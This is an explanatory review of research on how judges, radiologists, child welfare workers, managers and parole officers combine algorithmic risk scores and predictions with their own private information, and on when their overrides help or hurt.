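Suppose a shop manager forecasts sales of ten products with a model's help. The manager has no extra information about nine of them. The model correctly predicts sales of 100 units for each of these, and the manager's own guesses are off by 20. The manager knows that a festival will raise sales of the tenth product to 200, but the model still predicts 100. The table gives the total error across all ten products.

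| How the manager uses the model | Error on nine ordinary products | Error on the festival product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes halfway every time | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Always follows the model | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Departs only for the festival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adjusting halfway every time makes nine good forecasts worse and removes only half the error in the bad one. No fixed weight can bring the total below 100, because the right weight is 1 for the nine ordinary products and 0 for the tenth.

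In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong use the term "naive advice weighting" for the habit of giving an algorithm's advice a constant weight. In an online experiment, they asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to show this habit, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they had none.

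The same experimenters found two remedies. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even when they could not see how it combined those facts. In a further experiment, encouraging participants to use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, instead of averaging, cut the error by 34%. Both remedies prompt people to ask what the algorithm is missing, which also guards against double counting. However, the participants were forecasting sales online, and the remedies may help judges less, because a shop manager can usually recognise a festival more easily than a judge can recognise a cue that matters.

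### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether professionals notice when a score is wrong. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending it for investigation. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which combines hundreds of items of county data into one score.

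*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a tool for screening calls to a county's child welfare hotline. For each child named in a call, one model estimates the chance that the county will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a further call to the hotline. Both use records of earlier welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for the people involved. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score across both models and all the children. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the call gets a "mandatory screen-in" label, although a worker can still, with a supervisor's approval, decline to investigate.

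Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores from incomplete histories. Most displayed scores were still right or close to right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what each score should have been and compared workers' decisions with both the displayed and recalculated scores. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

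When the displayed score was too low, workers often screened the call in anyway. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Of the calls screened in, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and only 15% of the others. Workers also resisted some scores that were too high, screening in 57% of the calls that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls that carried it. Below the highest scores, they screened in overestimated and correctly scored calls at similar rates.

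These figures show that workers had useful information, but not that they spotted errors in the score. A worker who never looked at the screen would also have screened in more of the underestimated calls, because the families' situations were worse. Workers screened in calls that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whether the displayed placement score was right or more than 12 points too low. That suggests the number had little influence on those decisions. Workers did not ignore the tool altogether, though. After its launch, the screen-in rate for this group rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

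Much of the workers' advantage may have come from recorded information. They could open the county records that the tool had misread, and they had learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. The study is therefore better evidence that people can make up for faulty inputs than that they can improve on a model that works as designed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who had always worked with a score would do as well. Lee and colleagues cite other researchers who found that Allegheny's workers also reduced a racial disparity in the tool's recommendations.

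*How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they departed from a score, they often said that the algorithm put too much emphasis on historical data. That could be a good reason to override the score if the caseworker knows what has changed, such as a violent partner moving out. Otherwise it is only a reason to give old records less weight, and a model fitted to past outcomes has already estimated how much they should count.

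### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

The Allegheny researchers could not control what workers knew. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that controlled what 227 professional radiologists knew when they diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The experimenters varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's estimated probability of each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray.

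A patient's medical history helps distinguish illnesses that can look alike on an X-ray. An opaque patch may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and having no cough makes cancer more likely.

Some of the radiologists read each case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget it. Others read each case first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, since most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

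The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history cut their average error by 4%. That gain is small, and the benchmark may favour it somewhat because the five experts who set it had also seen the history.

The AI's predictions produced no average gain because they helped in some cases and did harm in others. They helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed those who were already confident, usually correctly, that the patient did not have the condition. Someone who combined evidence perfectly would never do worse on average with more of it, so the radiologists must have combined it badly.

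Agarwal and colleagues estimated how. In their best-fitting model, a radiologist's final odds are

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26.

For independent evidence, both exponents should be 1. If a radiologist starts at 20% and the AI's prediction is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the right answer is 50%, as in the bail example. The formula gives about 30% because the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

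The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray. This double counting can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates 60%, and the AI's figure is 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, it looks like support for the diagnosis, and the radiologist raises the estimate. But the AI has processed the same shadow. If it usually gives 60% or more to ill patients whose X-rays look like this, a figure of 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

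The data fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the ideal combination of the two sources would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight could not alone have caused this, because it would only have made their adjustments in the right direction too small. A lack of effort doesn't seem to explain it either, since paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference.

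In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people underused an AI's predictions more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they trusted the AI too little.

The radiologists' AI dates from 2019. With a newer system that took the clinical notes as input, radiologists would have less information that the model lacks, and its predictions would overlap more with theirs.

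### Trials in child protection and student advising

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which child protection workers had access to an algorithm for some cases but not others while deciding in real time which allegations to investigate. Across 4,681 observations, access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%.

Grimon and Mills attribute part of the benefit to the tool helping workers better scrutinise complementary information that the algorithm emphasised. The score may therefore have helped by guiding workers' attention as well as by giving them a number to average with their own estimate. The radiologists, by contrast, mostly had to reconcile two readings of the same image.

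Hospitals record injuries, the outcome used here, whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so selective labels are less of a problem than in bail. But the study compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, so it does not show whether workers using the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a newer trial by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, also found benefits. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received a risk score with the usual case records arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. This is good evidence that scores can help supervisors target their efforts, but weaker evidence about information the model does not have, because supervisors mostly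 changed their decisions in the direction of the score. A fall in referrals is also harder to interpret than a fall in injuries, since a child in foster care has less contact with the family that prompted the first referral.

Schechtman and co-authors ran a randomised trial at Georgia State University of a programme in which an algorithm helped advisers support students. According to Lee and colleagues, advisers plausibly used context from outside the algorithm to target roughly two thirds of their interventions. How advisers worked with students also affected the results.

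The two-thirds figure describes how advisers chose students and doesn't measure whether they chose well. An adviser who contacts a student the algorithm did not single out may have heard the student mention losing a job, or may be acting on a mistaken hunch. Researchers have to compare decisions with outcomes to tell these cases apart.

### Testing whether experts know something more

An expert may have valuable information that the model lacks and still predict less accurately than the model because they use the recorded facts badly. Comparing their accuracy therefore cannot show whether the expert has such information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that avoids this problem by comparing people whose recorded information is the same.

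Alur and colleagues applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with gut bleeding to hospital. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score for these patients, uses nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which a doctor can ask about. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as an error if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days.

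| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Rule: admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Rule: admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors had lower overall accuracy than both rules. They admitted many patients who could have gone home, which is understandable given the risk of missing a dangerous bleed.

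The test starts by pairing patients who are identical on all nine facts. Suppose the doctors admitted one member of a pair and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, they would have been as likely to admit the wrong patient as the right one. To imitate such doctors, Alur and colleagues randomly swapped or kept the two decisions in each pair and counted the errors again, repeating this 1,000 times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled versions, the doctors probably had information beyond the nine facts.

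Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, 44 pairs differed in both the doctors' decision and the outcome. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44. Guessing would have been right in about 22, and the chance of doing as well as the doctors by luck is less than one in a thousand. The result does not depend on how much worse it is to miss a bleed than to admit someone needlessly.

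Doctors can thus be less accurate than a simple rule and still know something that no algorithm could learn from those nine facts. Agarwal and colleagues found the same potential by fitting a statistical model that combined the radiologists' unaided estimates with the AI's predictions. Its AUC was 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists themselves did not achieve this gain when they saw the AI's predictions.

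The swap test does not allow for decisions that affect the outcome, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. Admission could affect it here, because a patient in hospital has more opportunity to receive an urgent procedure, which would make the admission count as correct. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The test is also harder to apply when a model uses hundreds of inputs, because few people match on all of them. Because it pools all the doctors, it cannot distinguish those with skill from those without, a difference that matters a great deal among bail judges.

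A positive result also applies only to the inputs the score used in the test. If the doctors' advantage came mainly from asking about blood thinners, the hospital could add that question to the score, and the doctors would have less reason to override the score.

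## Whether overrides improve decisions

An expert can know something that a model does not and still make worse decisions by overriding it. Overrides raise accuracy only if they correct the model's errors more often than they introduce new ones, and researchers often cannot tell which a given override did. To judge an override, researchers also need to know what the person was trying to achieve.

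### What the court record leaves out

Courts can see how defendants behave on release only if they release them. Because of this problem, known as selective labels, a court can find out when a judge was wrong to override the algorithm and release someone, but not when a judge was wrong to override it and detain someone. A court that reviewed only the mistakes it could see would conclude that its judges were too lenient, even if most of their errors were needless detentions.

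Researchers cannot safely infer how detained defendants would have behaved from released defendants with the same score. A judge may have detained one man because he threatened a witness and released another with the same record who had made no threat, so the second man's good behaviour is poor evidence of how the first would have behaved.

Even a complete record would not settle what sentencing should aim to achieve. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old with a high risk score out of prison may agree that the defendant is likely to reoffend, but think prison is wrong for someone so young.

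### Lenient and strict judges

In many courts, which judge a defendant gets depends on who is on duty, so over many cases each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release more defendants than others. Researchers can use that difference to learn about the kind of defendant stricter judges detain.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, and 18 of them miss court or commit a new offence. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 of them do. A researcher then removes the ten people with the highest risk scores from the lenient judge's 90 releases. If seven of those ten were among the 18 failures, 80 people and 11 failures remain. The algorithm has matched the strict judge's release rate with three fewer failures, and the researcher knows how all 90 people behaved.

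This method can test whether an algorithm would make better choices about whom to detain among the people the lenient judge released, but not whether the ten people that judge detained would have been safe to release. The algorithm also benefits from any outside information the lenient judge used to choose those ten.

Jon Kleinberg and co-authors used this kind of comparison to study bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Their algorithm built a series of decision trees, each focused on correcting the errors of the trees before it. According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), letting the algorithm decide whom to detain reduced crime by up to 24% in simulations without adding to the jail population. The simulations also suggested that racial disparities could fall at the same time.

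That result did much to raise hopes for risk scores, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the algorithm replaces the judge, whereas real courts give the score to a judge who can ignore it. The second is that every departure from the risk ranking is a mistake. If judges knowingly release some high-risk defendants for other reasons, such as their age, then part of the 24% results from those choices, and better prediction would not recover it.

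Ashesh Rambachan later looked for systematic prediction mistakes in the decisions of New York City judges. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, at least 20% of the judges make such mistakes about the risk of misconduct, given a defendant's characteristics. The true share may be higher. An algorithm can also predict better than a judge who makes no systematic mistakes, because that judge's predictions can still be noisy.

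### Holding the release rate fixed

A judge may override an algorithm because they rank defendants differently or because they want to release more or fewer people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated these reasons by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. The table shows why the distinction matters, using two imaginary judges who each hear 100 similar cases.

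| | People released | Failures among the judge's releases | Failures if the algorithm releases the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 18 (20%) | 18 (20%) |
| Judge B | 60 | 9 (15%) | 6 (10%) |

Judge B has the lower failure rate and looks more skilled. But an algorithm that released its 60 safest defendants would have had only six failures, so B's choices produced three extra. Judge A has a higher failure rate only because A releases more people, and does exactly as well as the algorithm would at that rate. The measure of a judge's discretion is therefore

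effect of discretion = judge's failure rate − algorithm's failure rate at the same release rate,

where a positive number means that the judge does worse.

Angelova and colleagues applied this measure to 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. They counted a failure when a released defendant missed court or was arrested again before the case ended. The city's algorithm recommended detention for defendants with the highest of six possible scores for new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

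The city suits the method because the law gives its bail judges a single aim. They may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. Judges also work rotating shifts, so among defendants who arrive at about the same time, chance largely determines who gets which judge.

The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in for real judges, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and their outcomes are unknown. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues first take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off. Suppose that when judges release 80% of this group, 12% of the people they release fail, and when judges release 90%, 13% fail. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for the whole group. Repeating this for different cut-offs produces a curve of the algorithm's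 estimated failure rate at release rates between about 70% and 100%.

The results depend heavily on this extrapolation. Without any assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But many judges release nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the extrapolation is short. A more cautious version stops at the most lenient judge and assumes the best or worst about everyone that judge detained. Even then, at least 87% of judges do worse than the algorithm.

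### Most judges do worse and a few do better

On average, the judges' discretion raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. This increase is about 15% of the average failure rate among released defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They report the same shares in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

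Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. A lottery's failure rate is the rate for all defendants, which is 14.7% according to the extrapolation. Among the people the judges released, the rate was 15.9%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have failed, so the defendants they detained were, on average, safer than those they released.

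This striking result is also the least certain. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 16.5%, about 19% of the detained defendants would have failed, and the judges would have done better than the lottery. The algorithm itself does only slightly better than the lottery. If a court released exactly the people whom the algorithm recommends for release, the estimated failure rate would be 13.8%, less than a percentage point below the lottery's, so a judge only slightly worse than the algorithm could also be worse than the lottery.

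Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could lower its failure rate by releasing everyone, even though the number of failures would rise from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants. The rate would fall only because the court had released more people.

Judges might also break the law's rule and pursue other aims. To test whether this explained the gap, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different definitions of failure. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They also compared judges with the algorithm within groups of defendants of similar age, education, race or charge. A judge who was simply lenient to the young should do well when compared only on young defendants, but in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Other aims are therefore unlikely to explain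 most of the gap, although these checks cannot rule out aims that favor some defendants within a group over others, such as concern for those with children.

Luck does not explain the differences between judges either. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After adjusting for statistical noise, they found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, so judges who did badly at first usually continued to do so.

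### What the more skilled judges do differently

The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Years of experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree did not predict skill. Police work was the only background that did. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group, but with 62 judges and a standard error of 12 points, that difference could easily be due to chance.

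The skilled and less skilled judges also used recorded information in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm uses, and the two imitations had nearly identical failure rates. The skilled judges did better than their imitation, while the less skilled judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come mostly from how they use information that the algorithm doesn't.

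The pretrial reports that judges read contain some of this information. Less skilled judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted misconduct especially well. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

Less skilled judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they cut their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while skilled judges did not change theirs. Most of the additional people they detained were ones the algorithm had recommended for release, and the failure rate did not noticeably improve.

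In a survey of 28 of the judges, skilled judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail, while less skilled judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors, especially race. Skilled judges also had smaller gaps than the algorithm in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

The skilled judges' results may partly reflect the release conditions they set, as well as better prediction. They set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have fewer failures even without being better at choosing whom to release.

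The "skilled" group in these comparisons can also include judges who probably did worse than the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges are noisy, so Angelova and colleagues classified a judge as less skilled only if there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm. They classified everyone else as skilled, so a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would count as skilled. The skilled group is therefore not the same as the 10% who beat the algorithm, and its distinguishing traits are only clues to what makes that 10% successful.

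### A trial that hid the score in half the cases

The mid-Atlantic study cannot show whether the algorithm helped the judges, because they always saw its advice. The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), can show this. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit.

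The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the results so far cover 1,891 cases from its first year. The table gives the results for missed court dates.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Signature bond, appeared | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

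Selective labels affect the bottom row, since nobody knows which of those defendants would have appeared without cash bail. But the trial can still show whether the advice changed the judge's total number of errors. The even- and odd-numbered groups were similar, so about the same share of each would have appeared if given a signature bond. The share in the second row is 0.6 percentage points lower when the judge saw the recommendation, so unnecessary cash bail, which falls in the bottom row, must have risen by about the same amount. Releases that ended in a missed court date also rose by 0.2 points, bringing the total increase in errors to about 0.8 points.

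A difference that small could easily be due to chance, because this simple calculation has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the details of each case and also found no significant change in errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The judge's overrides did not become noticeably more accurate either.

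Imai and colleagues found that the printout may have made the judge more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. These results are suggestive at best, because the data included only about 400 women. They found no substantial effect on racial differences in decisions.

To compare the judge with the tool alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at cases where the two disagreed. When the recommendation was hidden, the judge ordered a signature bond in 195 cases where the tool recommended cash bail, and the court saw how those defendants behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail and the tool did not recommend it, so the outcomes under the tool's advice are unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range for the tool's error rate by assuming the best and then the worst about those outcomes.

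Even at the favourable end of that range, the tool would have imposed much more needless cash bail than the judge did, particularly on non-white defendants. How much this matters depends on the weight given to each kind of error. For new violent crime, the judge clearly did better if a needless cash bail was given at least about a third of the weight of a violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better only if a needless cash bail was given at least 1.6 times the weight of a missed date. The tool was not clearly better at any relative weight between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1.

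### Why both results can be right

The algorithm outperformed most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the tool in Dane County did worse than the judge. Part of the difference comes from where each comparison set the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off until it released as many people as the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's unadjusted recommendations, which were for cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge. A harsher rule will impose more needless bail even if it ranks defendants well. The Dane County result is therefore evidence against the county's formula for turning scores into recommendations, but the scores themselves might still rank defendants better than the judge does.

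The trial also involved only one judge, who made decisions both with and without the tool. If 10% of judges can beat an algorithm, this judge may have been one of them. The trial doesn't show how a less skilled judge would have compared with the tool.

Judges in the two courts also had different information. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city had less opportunity to learn anything useful beyond the algorithm's inputs. They usually decided from the pretrial report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor.

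Finally, the trial was too small to detect modest effects. Its margin of error was several points, so it could have missed a benefit as large as the 2.4-point loss that Angelova and colleagues measured, although the two figures are on different scales. The trial is good evidence that the tool did not greatly change this judge's decisions, but only weak evidence that it had no effect.

Neither study supports a general rule that judges should override less or more. In both places, judges given a risk score still decided largely as they saw fit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise conclude from the wider research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

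### Sparing the young in Virginia

Sentencing judges may legitimately consider more than risk, so their overrides are harder to assess. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened after Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for two groups in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low scores, and raised the upper end of the recommended sentence for sex offenders with high scores. Judges had the final say in both cases.

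Judges did respond to the scores. Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, two groups that were much alike except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative.

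Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed for offenders who were eligible for a risk score and for those who were not. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, leaving total incarceration for nonviolent offenders unchanged. Reoffending should have fallen if the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous people, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

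One possible reason is that prison makes high-risk people more likely to reoffend later, offsetting the crimes it prevents while they are inside. In the data, however, incarceration reduced reoffending overall for up to seven years after sentencing. Another possible reason is that the scores predicted reoffending poorly. Even a tool that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, though both that tool and the original could still separate many higher-risk offenders from lower-risk ones.

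The judges' treatment of young defendants was a clearer part of the explanation. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants had high scores, but judges often gave them lenient sentences anyway. The table shows how much worse young defendants fared relative to older ones after judges began receiving the scores, and how much worse they would have fared if judges had always followed the recommendations.

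| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | up 4 percentage points | up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A judge who gives a high-risk young person a lenient sentence on that principle has not misjudged the risk, even though the sentence is an error by the tool's standard. The overrides made the tool less effective at preventing crime, but they may have achieved what the judges wanted.

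The sentences alone cannot prove that motive, because judges who underestimated young offenders' risk would have produced the same pattern, but the long legal tradition makes a difference in aims more plausible. Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail the young also influences bail decisions. If so, simulations like Kleinberg's overstate how many mistakes judges make. Angelova and colleagues partly address this concern by comparing defendants of similar age, among whom judges in their city still did worse than the algorithm.

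Black defendants had substantially higher scores than others, although the tool did not use race. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities in sentencing, but they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants relative to white ones. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward high-scoring white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same score.

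A belief that young people deserve mercy does not by itself explain why judges would treat people with the same score differently by race. Prejudice could explain it, but so could outside information or other differences between the cases. Simulations suggested that racial disparities might have increased slightly if judges had always followed the recommendations.

Average sentences for sex offenders unexpectedly fell, even though the new guidelines allowed only longer sentences for this group. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if they were lenient and the person reoffended. This is speculative, but it fits with evidence from Kentucky, where Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases.

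The figures for Virginia come from the 2019 draft. The abstract of the 2024 version gives no numbers but keeps the main conclusion that judges systematically departed from the recommendations and that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. The two abstracts differ on the effects of full compliance. The 2019 abstract stressed higher incarceration of young people and a possible small increase in racial disparities. The 2024 abstract does not mention race and says that full compliance would have lengthened young people's sentences but reduced incarceration overall. By that account, judges' overrides shortened young people's sentences but increased incarceration overall.

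### Hiring, medicine and parole

Like judges' decisions, managers' hiring decisions are hard to evaluate, because a firm never sees how well a rejected applicant would have worked. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li got around this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) by comparing managers instead of individual decisions. Managers who overrode more recommendations ended up with worse workers, as Angelova and colleagues report. If managers were overriding because they could spot talent that the recommendations missed, those who did it more would be expected to end up with better workers. The result suggests that many of the overrides were mistakes, though it concerns managers' averages, and some overrides may have been good.

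Studies of doctors give mixed evidence on whether departing from guidelines improves decisions. According to Angelova and colleagues, Jason Abaluck and co-authors found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by differences in how patients responded to treatment. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Yet Amy Finkelstein and co-authors found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. Doctors have good reason to choose well for their own families, so some departures may reflect expertise.

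Some overrides by parole officers in Georgia appear to reduce new arrests. The officers receive a risk score from 1 to 10 with a recommended level of supervision, which they can raise or lower. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people with scores near the points where the recommendation changes. When officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, the chance of a new arrest within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower. When they chose lighter supervision, there was no significant difference.

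The officers chose which recommendations to override, however, so the groups may have differed from the start. Assamidanov and Powell argue that this makes their estimate cautious, because officers gave closer supervision to people with more violent records, who should have been more likely to reoffend. But in their data, people under closer supervision were also older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, which would make new arrests less likely. The study also uses the random assignment of officers to parolees, but its main analysis compares people by whether an officer overrode the recommendation for them, which was not random.

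Unlike a bail override, which changes who goes free, a parole override changes how closely an officer supervises someone. Closer supervision might help anyone, so even if it did reduce arrests, that would not prove that the officers had chosen well. To show that they had, researchers would have to find that closer supervision helped the people officers picked more than it would have helped others with the same score.

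## How prejudice can turn a fair prediction into an unfair decision

Virginia's judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high risk scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. A decision-maker can treat two people differently even when a model gives them the same prediction, and whether changing the model would help depends on the reason for the different treatment.

### Beliefs, dislike and averages

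A loan officer who is harder on one group of applicants may wrongly believe that its members default more often than others, which economists call inaccurate statistical discrimination. Or the officer may judge their risk correctly but not want to lend to them, which is called taste-based discrimination. Both are forms of prejudice. In accurate statistical discrimination, the officer is right that the group defaults more often on average, and holds that against every member, including the reliable ones.

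Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, use a simple model of hiring to show where each one enters. An employer sees a worker's test result and combines it with a belief about the worker's group:

estimate = w × test result + (1 − w) × believed group average.

The weight w is larger when the employer considers the test more reliable. The employer hires anyone whose estimate reaches a set bar. A belief about the group, true or false, changes the estimate, so it affects how the employer reads the test. Dislike of the group raises the bar without changing the estimate. In lending, the risk score corresponds to the test and the cut-off to the bar.

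Some systems show only a recommendation, so the person has no number to reinterpret. Prejudice can then affect which recommendations the person overrides. Suppose two applicants from different groups narrowly miss the cut-off, and both have just started a new job. An officer might override the refusal for only one of them. The officer may believe that people from the other applicant's group soon lose their jobs, or may be less inclined to do them a favour.

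### Different causes, identical decisions

Records of decisions often don't show whether an employer held a false belief about a group or disliked it. Suppose an employer estimates each applicant's ability by averaging their test score with their group's average, and hires anyone whose estimate is at least 60. The employer correctly believes that men and women both average 60, so every applicant needs a test score of 60. A second employer uses the same rule but wrongly believes that women average 50, so a woman needs 70, because the average of 70 and 50 is 60. A third knows the correct average but dislikes hiring women and requires an estimate of 65 from them. A woman again needs 70, because the average of 70 and 60 is 65.

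The second and third employers would make the same decision about every applicant. Researchers have often overlooked the first explanation. Bohren and colleagues reviewed nearly three decades of economics papers on discrimination and found that fewer than 7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

Giving the employers more evidence of the same kind can distinguish the two. If they see two equally reliable tests instead of one, the weight on the average test result rises from one half to two thirds. A woman then needs an average of 65 from the employer with the false belief, and 67.5 from the one with the higher bar. With many tests, the first figure falls to 60, the same as for men, because good evidence about an individual outweighs a false belief about the group. The second never falls below 65, because more evidence does not remove the employer's dislike.

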